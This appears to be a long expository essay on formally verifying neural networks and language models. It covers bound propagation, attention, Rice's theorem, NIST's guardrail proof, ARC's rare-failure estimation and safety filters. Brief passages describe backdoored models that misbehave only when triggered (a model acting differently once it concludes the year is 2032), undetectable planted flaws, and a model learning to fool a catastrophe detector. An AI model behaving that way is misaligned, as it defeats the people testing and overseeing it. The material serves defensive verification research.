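With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only run the model and look at its answers has to try practically every prompt in the worst case, because the model might misbehave only on a prompt the verifier skipped.

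The number of inputs is only part of the problem. Verifiers can often cover far more image inputs than that in one proof, because the images fill a box. Prompts don't, so a verifier first needs some other region that contains the prompts of interest.

A language model's first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019). Most researchers draw the region around these embeddings. A verifier can then let every entry vary by up to ε, just as it does with pixels. But there is a lot of empty space between the embeddings of actual tokens. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate that an ε of 0.002 is about 7 per cent of the change needed to reach the nearest other token. A region of that size contains only the original text, so a proof about it covers no other prompt that a user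 could type.

Distance between embeddings is also a poor measure of difference in meaning. Adding the single token "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase may preserve the meaning even if every token changes.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a region that comes closer to what people care about. For each word, they take the smallest convex shape containing the embeddings of all its synonyms, and let every word vary within its own shape. If each of 20 words has five alternatives, the region contains about 95 trillion sentences. It also contains blends of word embeddings that nobody can type, and a proof can fail because the network misbehaves on one of those.

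Often the property we want to prove is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word with a dictionary synonym, GPT-2's most likely next token changed in 21 per cent of cases. Some of these changes are harmless, since a different word can call for a different continuation. A more useful property would concern the meaning of the whole answer, but nobody has defined such a property exactly.

Even very small language models are hard to certify against synonym substitution. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests models with two layers of 64 units, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running summary. For models with ordinary training, the verifier could not certify any text. Attacks showed that these models are robust on at most about 50 per cent of texts, but the true share could be as low as zero. The verifier's bounds were between a hundred and a hundred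 thousand times too wide.

### Attention and normalisation

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, attention calculates a score s for every token up to that point, which measures how relevant that token is. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_K)).

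The result is an average of the information from all K tokens, using these weights.

Attention scores are harder to bound than the outputs of an ordinary layer, partly because an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers, while an attention score is the dot product of two lists of numbers that both depend on the input. For example, if two factors both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that bounds the factors separately has to allow for anything from −1 to 1.

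Second, the weights depend on one another. Suppose two tokens have scores between −0.5 and 0.5, so each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. If both tokens carry the value 10, their weighted average is always 10. A verifier that doesn't account for the weights adding up to 1 can only bound the average between 5.4 and 14.6.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) finds the exact limits of the weighted average when only a range is known for each score. If the other scores stay fixed, raising one score moves the average in only one direction, so the average is lowest with every score at one end of its range. The tokens with the lowest values get their highest scores, and the rest get their lowest. Only the dividing line between the two groups is unknown, so with 16 tokens there are 17 cases to compare instead of 65,536.

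They tested this on small transformers that classify handwritten digits, with each picture cut into 16 patches used as tokens. For a model that only distinguishes 0 from 1, with changes of up to 0.03 in brightness, the share of correctly classified pictures that could be certified rose from 20.3 per cent with the older method, CROWN, to 77.8 per cent. For a model that distinguishes all ten digits, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. No method can get tighter limits from the score ranges alone, so further progress requires tracking how the scores vary together.

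Transformers also normalise the list of numbers for each token, usually by subtracting the list's average and dividing by its spread (the standard deviation). Dividing by an uncertain number loosens the bounds. If an entry's distance from the average is at most 0.5 and the spread is between 0.1 and 1, the verifier has to allow results from −5 to 5. No entry in a normalised list of d numbers can exceed √(d − 1), which stops the bounds from growing forever. But for GPT-2 this limit is 27.7, while a typical entry is about 1, so the bounds can still be very wide.

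Each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before. Zhang and colleagues measured this in GPT-2, which has twelve layers, by checking whether CROWN could prove that the token with the largest attention weight stays the same throughout a small box. It could do so in 43.5 per cent of cases in the first layer and 0.2 per cent in the second.

### How far verifiers had got by 2026

Zhang and colleagues got much further with a method designed for transformers. It represents the scores as polynomials in the input, which keeps their products exact, and it uses the fact that attention weights add up to 1. To reach a deeper layer, it approximates everything below that layer by a single linear function of the input and adds an allowance for the error, instead of passing bounds through each layer in turn.

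The table gives their main results. The last column shows the share of cases in which an attack program found no counterexample, which is the most any verifier could have certified.

| Model | Weights | ε | What stays the same | Certified | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 million | 0.002 | Label of a film review | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.001 | Top attention weight, layer 1 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
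| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.001 | Top attention weight, layer 2 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 0.0005 | Top attention weight, layer 2 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.002 | Next token, among the 20 likeliest | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.002 | Next token, among all 50,257 | 40.0% | – |

BERT-tiny is a two-layer model, used here to label reviews as positive or negative. The second-layer tests on GPT-2 used inputs of only eight tokens. Each test took about 45 minutes on GPT-2 medium, compared with 22 seconds on the smaller GPT-2.

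Only the first-layer results are strict proofs. The others depend on the error allowance being large enough, and Zhang and colleagues set it by estimating the error from random samples and multiplying the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The allowance was probably large enough, since attack programs found no counterexample to a certified result in 450 tests. Zhang and colleagues also derived a strict limit on the error, but in a small four-layer model it was at least 75 times the sampled estimate. With an allowance that large, the certified rates would presumably be much lower. Even the best results cover only one actual text each, because ε is at most 0.002 throughout. Zhang and colleagues did analyse some regions that span five paraphrases of a sentence and are up to 3,500 times as wide, but only for attention in BERT-tiny's first layer.

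Ladner and Althoff propose verifying a large model one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the ordinary layers after it. For each block, a verifier would prove that every input in one box leads to an output in another. If each output box fits inside the next block's input box, the proofs combine into one for the whole model. They have not yet managed to combine the proofs. They built the input boxes from sampled texts, and at GPT-2's sixth layer the box they could handle was about five times too small. Enlarging it also enlarges the next block's output box. They suggest retraining some blocks to be more robust, much as certified training does for image classifiers.

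### Replacing the transformer with a simpler machine

Agarwal and colleagues want to translate the transformer into a weighted automaton, which is easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed number of states, reads one token at a time, and has a weight for each move between states. It computes its output for a text by multiplying the weights along each possible route through the states and adding up the products. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

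The translation applies to a one-layer transformer and has two steps. The first step rewrites attention to process tokens in order, keeping a running total of e^s, where s is a token's attention score, and a running weighted average. This is exact, but the scores depend on the latest token, so the calculation has to start again whenever a new token arrives.

The second step fits an automaton to the model's outputs. It uses a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and each cell holds the model's output for the two joined together. If every row is a combination of a small set of rows, a small automaton can reproduce the table. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the table has about 10²⁰ cells even if beginnings and endings are limited to two tokens each. The translation therefore has the same problem it was meant to avoid, which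 is that there are too many inputs to check.

Agarwal and colleagues also describe a test of whether a model's outputs match those of a given automaton. The test needs only samples from the model, so it works even when the weights are secret. However, it establishes only an approximate match, with high probability, so it could miss a rare failure.

### Rice's theorem

Some researchers argue that proofs about advanced AI are impossible in principle. They often cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no checker can reliably judge what every possible program computes.

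No checker can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints a certain forbidden sentence. Suppose one could. For any program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden, then prints the sentence. The new program prints the sentence if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could decide whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every Q.

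The theorem allows a checker that sometimes fails to reach an answer, and it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the seL4 kernel. It also doesn't apply to a language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its prompts and answers, which always finishes. Any question about such a model's outputs is decidable, because in principle one could try every possible prompt. But that would take at least 10¹⁰⁰ runs, and checking neural networks is NP-hard in general.

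An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to what Rice's theorem describes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that nobody can verify that a system with unbounded learning stays within human constraints, and that limiting it to finite hardware doesn't help. The paper bases the second claim on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary statement in a standard logical language is true in some finite structure. But the theorem covers structures of any finite size. A single computer with a known amount of memory has a finite number of states, so questions about it are decidable, however long they take.

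### The proof that NIST announced

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails are the filters and rules meant to stop a chatbot from answering harmful requests. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, builds on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that can express arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable.

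*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the shortest program that outputs a given text. A very short program can output a million repetitions of the letter "a", but not a given sequence of a million random letters. There are only finitely many programs of at most n bits, and each outputs at most one text. Vassilev assumes that there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since adding harmless words to a forbidden prompt always makes another. Some forbidden prompts must therefore need programs longer than n bits.

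Suppose that a checker could prove this about one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, in order of length, until it found such a proof, and output the prompt. This program has to contain the checker and the number n, but n takes up little space: 20 bits if n is a million. For large enough n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that has no program that short. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove such a statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

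The argument shows that a checker can't always prove how far a prompt can be compressed. It doesn't follow that some prompt will get past any set of guardrails, because a guardrail only has to block or allow a prompt, and it can do that without proving how compressible the prompt is. Vassilev also defines the forbidden prompts as the ones that the policy blocks, so the guardrail already stops every prompt in the proof.

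The claim is also false in general. Suppose a filter lets through only a thousand approved questions, and someone has checked that the model answers all of them safely. The filter is a finite set of rules, and no prompt can get around it. Such a chatbot would be much less useful, and there may well be a theorem about how useful a completely secure chatbot can be, but that would be a different claim from this one.

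Vassilev gives a second version, for models with a limit on prompt length, that concerns the same statement about compression. In one of its two cases, every forbidden prompt has a short program, so the statement is false. The proof counts the checker's failure to prove the statement as a limitation, but a sound checker should never prove a false statement.

NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails continuously, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make attacks require more resources than attackers have. This seems like good advice, but the best evidence for it comes from experiments. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the defences it tested had nearly 0 per cent robustness against strong attacks by attackers with access to the model's weights.

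Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant certain flaws that nobody could feasibly detect by inspecting it. If a network comes from an untrusted source, finding no flaws is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

### Proofs about one bounded system

It is still possible to prove a limited property of one particular defence, despite Rice's theorem and Vassilev's argument. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* does this for safety detectors, which decide whether a prompt is harmful. It uses randomised smoothing, which works for models of any size, but randomly alters tokens instead of adding noise to pixels. The proof bounds how much an attacker can change the overall result by changing a few tokens of the original prompt.

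For a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, the guarantee covered changes to 2.02 tokens on average, on a standard collection of harmful requests. When the attacker could only add tokens at the end, the guarantee for a detector based on the much smaller Llama-3-8B covered 6.41 added tokens on average. These guarantees cover real prompts, unlike the small boxes around embeddings. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2 trillion ways to change two tokens of a 20-token prompt. But the guarantees don't apply if an attacker rewrites the whole request.

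Cryptographers can already prove that a reply came from a particular model, even for much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove this for each reply. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), it produces these proofs for a model with 400 billion weights, about 3,200 times as many as GPT-2, at 110 tokens a second on one GPU. This is possible because each proof covers a single calculation that has already taken place, so the number of other possible prompts is irrelevant. A system like this can't show that the replies are safe, but if someone proved that a certain set of weights was safe, it could show users that their replies came from those weights.

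## Can understanding a network's internals take the place of a full proof?

A verifier calculates with a network's weights without any account of what they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned. Knowing the algorithm might shorten proofs, just as knowing that a heated room warms up was enough for the thermostat's designer.

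*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on very small transformers. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has one attention layer and lacks the feed-forward layers and normalisation steps of a typical language model. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models and set out to prove a lower limit on each one's accuracy.

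### Proofs that use the mechanism

There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, which is 99.92 per cent on average. But sequences of 20 numbers would require checking about 10³⁶ cases.

The models simply attend more to larger numbers and copy the numbers they attend to into the output. Increasing a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so in the sequence 50, 50, 50, 51, the 51 gets 53 per cent of the attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

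A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. If a model answers correctly on (5, 5, 30, 12), (9, 9, 30, 12) and a few similar sequences, it must also answer correctly on (5, 9, 30, 12). The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. It also calculates the effect of each part of the model once and reuses the result.

Even shorter proofs use the fact that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last. They put all the much smaller numbers in one group and use the worst case for that group. They also bound parts of the calculation separately, which can make the overall bound much weaker. Suppose y and z lie between 0 and 1, and the goal is to find the lowest value of 10y + (z − 10y). The true answer is 0, but the lowest values of the two terms are 0 and −10, which add up to −10. Gross and colleagues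 tighten the bound by moving the average of the second term over z, which is 0.5 − 10y, into the first. The terms become 0.5 and z − 0.5, whose lowest values add up to 0.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
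| The same, without moving the average | 2 million | 34.9% |

As with generalisation bounds, an ordinary test gives a more accurate figure than the short proofs, so the experiment is more interesting for what it shows about proofs. Shorter proofs needed more knowledge of the mechanism and gave weaker guarantees. Among short proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for models that fitted the description of the mechanism more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using such proofs to grade explanations of a network, since an accurate and simple explanation should lead to a short proof with a tight bound.

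### Small errors that add up

The description of the mechanism is only approximately true. How much attention each number gets depends on a table with 64 rows and 64 columns. The strongest pattern in the table gives larger numbers more attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest of the table looks like noise.

This table is the product of four smaller ones stored in the model, and multiplying them out takes time. To save that time, Gross and colleagues tried keeping only the main pattern in each smaller table and bounding what was left over. Each leftover was small, but they didn't know how the leftovers combined, so they had to assume the worst combination. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing.

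The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error grows with each layer of a network. Suppose a unit adds up 1,000 errors of equal size, each multiplied by either 0.032 or −0.032. If the signs of the products are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about as large as one of the original errors. If the products all have the same sign, the total is 32 times as large as one of the original errors. Over four such layers, the worst case grows to about a million times the typical error.

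A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone proves that the signs don't line up. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why the signs don't line up, and they suggest replacing the worst case with a typical one, which means giving up certainty.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that funded this work, has taken up that suggestion. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks because the notion of proof is too strict. It proposes instead heuristic explanations, which list the structure that people or programs have found in a system and give the best estimate assuming there is no other structure. For example, someone who can't prove how often 0 appears among the digits of π can treat the digits as random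 and estimate one time in ten.

Such an estimate is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs. Someone who knew nothing else about the circuit would guess that it outputs "true" half the time. But its last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" if either of its inputs is true, so a better estimate is 75 per cent. Accounting for a pattern in the NOT gates raises the estimate to 78 per cent. Finally, one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half, so one of them is always true and the answer is 100 per cent. Unlike the earlier explanations, this last one is also a proof.

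ARC scores explanations in bits. If an explanation gives "true" a probability of p, recording that all 256 possible inputs produce "true" takes 256 · log₂(1/p) bits, and the explanation itself takes a few more. The total is 256 bits with no explanation, 107 with the OR gate alone, and 23 with the full pattern. As with compression bounds, a lower total means the explanation captures more of the structure.

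ARC produced a heuristic explanation for Gross and colleagues' small transformers. It roughly follows the proof with three different numbers, but estimates the leftover errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

### Events too rare to sample

ARC mainly wants such estimates for failures that testing would miss. Low-probability estimation means estimating how likely a model is to show a specified behavior, on inputs from a specified source, when that behavior is too rare to appear in a random sample.

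With N samples, the natural estimate of an event's probability is the share of samples in which it occurs. If the true probability p is 1/(100N), there is a 99 per cent chance that the event never occurs and the estimate is zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 1/N, which is 100 times p. The root-mean-square error is about √(p/N), or ten times p, so guessing zero without sampling would be more accurate. If the event never occurs in the sample, that does give an upper limit of about 3/N on its probability, but it can't show whether the event is a hundred or a million times rarer than that.

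In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) explains why ARC cares about such rare events. A model might behave well until it concludes that the year is 2032, then do something completely different. This change would almost never happen in tests but would become common in 2032.

Knowing a model's structure could make it easier to estimate the risk of a rare failure. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds one time in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸. But the independence assumption failed for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, so the method also has to find anything that makes the conditions occur together.

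ARC's more general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Running a network on 1/ε² random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output. According to the principle, some "mechanistic" method can achieve an error at least as low in comparable time, given the weights and an explanation at most proportional to them in length. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, the method has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

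ARC has no exact definition of "mechanistic", but it roughly means never assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Suppose a program takes n-bit inputs and we would estimate from its known structure that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs we test. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic method would give only 100/2ⁿ. ARC accepts this seemingly perverse result because it believes that if the output really is always 1, there is a reason, which the explanation should include.

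### Random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ARC, shows that a mechanistic method can estimate the average output of one kind of network more efficiently than sampling. The networks are untrained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. The inputs are also drawn from a normal distribution.

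This method passes a description of how the values are distributed from each layer to the next, whereas bound propagation passes limits on the values. Suppose a unit adds two independent inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8, and each input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The sum then follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After ReLU, its average is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Estimating this average from a million samples would give a typical error of 0.0006.

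In later layers the values no longer follow a bell curve exactly. The method therefore tracks cumulants, which are numbers that describe a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. The higher orders are zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the distribution departs from one. Multiplying by weights changes the cumulants according to an exact formula, and the method approximates the effect of ReLU with the first terms of a series. If it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ. With K = 3, doubling the width divides the squared error by about eight.

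For a network with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the best version of their method takes time proportional to only n/ε². The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough ε, and polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer and the same number of arithmetic operations, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised the code.

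Wu and colleagues estimated how often a unit's input exceeds a high threshold, a rare event, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, their error was under 30 per cent of the true probability, while sampling would have a typical error of 1,000 per cent. Their method was more accurate than all the alternatives they tried until the events were nearly as rare as one in 57 million.

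Deep networks remain a problem. ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd ran a public competition for better methods, and its first phase used random networks with 32 layers. The best entries tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a summary that a participant wrote with the help of a language model, reports that the advantage of ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32. For the second phase, which closed in October 2026, the organisers chose wider networks with 16 layers to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

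### Trained networks

Nobody has yet matched these results for trained networks. Random weights have no pattern, so the method can safely ignore most higher-order cumulants. Training selects weights that work together, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that particular higher-order cumulants can then matter a great deal. The problem is hard even for tiny trained networks, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

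Wu and colleagues trained a network with eight units per layer to imitate a random network with 16, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. ARC has also partly solved the case of a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the weights after that layer.

Hilton's talk describes tests of ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained language models with one to four layers. These outputs occur between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and the tests allowed enough computation for about 100,000 runs. A method that recombines parts of the model's last internal layer did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered source that makes the event more common and then weights each case by how likely it was under the original source, did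 better still. It can fail when nobody knows how to make the event more common, as with a model that produces the output only in 2032.

ARC hopes to handle trained networks by running a second program during training. This program would record each piece of structure as gradient descent creates it, and give the record to the estimator as the explanation. That might also help with flaws that nobody could find by inspecting the finished weights, such as those that Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant. But one of ARC's researchers writes in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

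ARC's director estimates about a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. If the plan fails, Christiano thinks this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

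### Whether such an estimate is a guarantee

A heuristic estimate of one network's failure rate is not a guarantee, because it has not been proved. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on their method's average error over random choices of weights, but the error could be larger for any particular network, and a trained network's weights are not chosen at random.

Proofs also rest on assumptions, but people can often check them, as with the thermostat's sensor. A heuristic estimate rests on the assumption that nobody has overlooked any important structure, which people can't check in a comparable way. ARC believes that when an estimate is wrong, some further explanation would always correct it. That may be true, but the explanation might be found only after the failure.

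Even a correct estimate of the average probability of catastrophe may not be enough against an attacker. If one in 10¹⁸ of 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely prompts causes a catastrophe, 10⁸² prompts do. ARC plans to have one program search for sources of inputs that make the estimated probability as high as possible, while training changes the model to lower it. Finding such a source is easier than finding an actual bad prompt, because the source only has to produce bad prompts often enough for the estimator to detect the risk. The plan also requires a reliable definition of a catastrophe, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the program that detects catastrophes could learn to fool it.

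If the method works for large trained networks, its estimates would still be valuable. Very high reliability requires strong grounds for confidence before testing begins, and no proof can currently provide them for large language models. An estimate based on how the model works could provide them if the method had already correctly predicted the failure rates of many other trained models. Researchers can use sampling to check such predictions only where failures are fairly common, so for the rarest failures they would have to trust that the method still works.

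## Can a proven system contain a learned part?

Most of the methods so far require proving or estimating something about the network itself. Engineers can avoid this by building the rest of the system so that the guarantee holds whatever the network outputs. The network can then be any size, and nobody has to know how it works.

### Safety filters

A safety filter sits between a controller and a machine and changes any command that could break a limit. Take the system x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), where x must stay at or below 1. The filter uses the distance to the limit, 1 − x, as its barrier function and lets it shrink by at most half in each step, so u can be at most 0.5(1 − x).

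Suppose the network outputs 0.3 at x = 0.8, which would take x to 1.1. The filter cuts the command to 0.1, so x goes to 0.9. If the network keeps outputting 0.3, the filter cuts the next command to 0.05 and the one after to 0.025, so x approaches 1 but never passes it. The filter would have left a command of 0.05 at x = 0.8 unchanged. The proof uses only the filter's rule and the equation for x, so it also holds for a network that an attacker has tampered with.

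The halving rule blocks a command of 0.2, which would also have kept x within the limit, to provide a robustness margin. If commands are b times as strong as the model assumes, the largest allowed command multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − 0.5b, which isn't negative as long as b is at most 2. A filter that allowed any move up to the limit would fail as soon as b exceeded 1.

Measurement errors are harder to handle. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low and the network keeps pushing x up, x rises towards 1.05. If engineers know the maximum error, they can set the filter's limit at 0.95 instead. They can handle disturbances similarly. If wind can push x up by 0.02 in any step, the filter has to subtract 0.02 from the largest command it allows. Above x = 0.96 the largest allowed command is then negative, so the filter must actively pull x back down. The guarantee fails if the machine can't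 do that, as with a heater, which can't cool a room.

With several state variables and commands, the filter usually solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted command closest to the network's. Finding the barrier function is still the hard part. Schoellig and colleagues list safety filters among the sources of guarantees for model-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a model of the system from data. In that case, the filter also needs a limit on the learned model's error.

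A filter also doesn't make the network useful. If a robot's network always steers straight at a pillar, the filter will stop the robot in front of the pillar and keep it there.

### A proven backup controller

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design (unrelated to the simplex method for linear programs) in the 1990s. In this design, a monitor switches to a simpler, proven controller when the main one has problems. Sha's standard example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated main flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

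The earlier system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), with u between −1 and 1, shows how the monitor works. The backup controller u = −0.7x, cut off at those limits, brings the system back toward zero from any state between −5 and 5. The monitor calculates where the network's command would take x, and uses the backup if the result is more than 4.5 from zero. At x = 4, a command of 0.5 would take x to 5.3, from which no controller could recover. The monitor therefore uses the backup, which commands −1 and takes x to 3.8.

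The gap between 4.5 and 5 leaves room for disturbances. From 4.5, the backup takes x to 4.4, so a disturbance of up to 0.1 can't move x outside the range from −4.5 to 4.5. The monitor has to add the same 0.1 when it checks the network's commands. It can also switch to the backup when the network responds late or crashes, so engineers only have to prove the monitor, the switch and the backup correct. Rohrs and colleagues recommended a similar backup for adaptive controllers.

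Some aircraft already use this design around a human pilot. Since 2014, American F-16 fighters have carried a system that keeps calculating whether an automatic climb could still avoid the ground. When a climb is about to become too late, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

Safety filters and Simplex both need an accurate enough model, a measured state and a safe action that is always available, and these are hardest to provide where people most want to use neural networks. If a car finds pedestrians with a vision network, a filter that relies on the network's output will not brake for a pedestrian the network has missed. The guarantee therefore depends on the network, unless a separate sensor such as radar measures the distance. A safe action is also hard to guarantee for a car, because braking to a stop is usually safe but not on a railway crossing.

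### Following a forecast at limited risk

Algorithm designers have a similar way of using a network they don't trust. The skier from earlier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10. Without a forecast, no deterministic rule can guarantee that the skier pays less than 1.9 times the lowest possible cost. A skier who follows a network's prediction of the season's length pays the lowest possible cost when the prediction is right, but if the network wrongly predicts a short season, the skier may rent for 100 days and pay ten times as much as necessary.

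*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Manish Purohit, Zoya Svitkina and Ravi Kumar, 2018) gives a compromise. The skier picks a number λ between 0 and 1, with a smaller λ meaning more trust in the forecast. If the network predicts a season of at least ten days, the skier buys on day 10λ, and otherwise on day 10/λ, rounding up in both cases. Whatever the price of the skis, the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the lowest possible cost if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times that cost if it is wrong.

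With λ = 0.5, these limits are 1.5 and 3. The skier buys on day 5 after a forecast of a long season and on day 20 after a forecast of a short one. If the network correctly predicts a long season, the skier pays 4 + 10 = 14 instead of the best possible 10. If it correctly predicts a short one, the skier only rents, which is the best choice. The worst mistake is to forecast a short season when the season lasts 20 days or more, which makes the skier pay 19 + 10 = 29 instead of 10. Near misses cost less. For example, if the forecast is nine days and the season lasts eleven, the skier pays 11 instead of 10.

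No deterministic rule avoids this trade-off. To pay at most 15 after a correct forecast of a long season, the skier has to buy by day 6. If the season ends that day, the skier pays 15, which is 2.5 times the 6 that renting throughout would have cost. This ratio approaches 3 as skis get more expensive relative to a day's rent.

Whether a forecast is worth following depends on how often it is right. With λ = 0.5, the worst ratios are 1.4 after a correct forecast and 2.9 after a wrong one. Their weighted average is below 1.9 if the forecast is right more than two-thirds of the time. That accuracy is statistical and may not hold if the climate changes, but the limit of 2.9 holds however often the forecast is wrong.

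More recent work uses forecasts given as probabilities. Judy Hanwen Shen, Ellen Vitercik and Anders Wikum, in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions* (2025), assume that the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. Their skier relies more on a forecast when the probability is close to 0 or 1. The resulting bound is on the average cost, so it holds only if the forecasts remain calibrated in future seasons.

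These guarantees don't require a model of the weather, because the algorithm limits its losses by tracking how much it has spent. They therefore work only where someone can write down the cost of every outcome.

### Checking what the network produces

Sometimes a program can check a network's answer. Suppose a network is asked to sort a million items by listing their positions in order. A program can confirm that every position appears once and that no item is smaller than the one before it, which takes at most 999,999 comparisons. If the check fails, the program runs merge sort, which takes at most 18,951,425 comparisons. The result is therefore always in order, and the worst case takes about 5 per cent more comparisons than merge sort alone.

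For most properties of computer programs, no such quick check exists. But an AI model that writes a program can also write a proof that the program works, in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this is one of the best uses for language models, because it doesn't matter if they make up nonsense. The kernel rejects an invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The guarantee covers the finished program, which is ordinary software and runs without the network that wrote it.

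Until recently, such proofs took too much expert work for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

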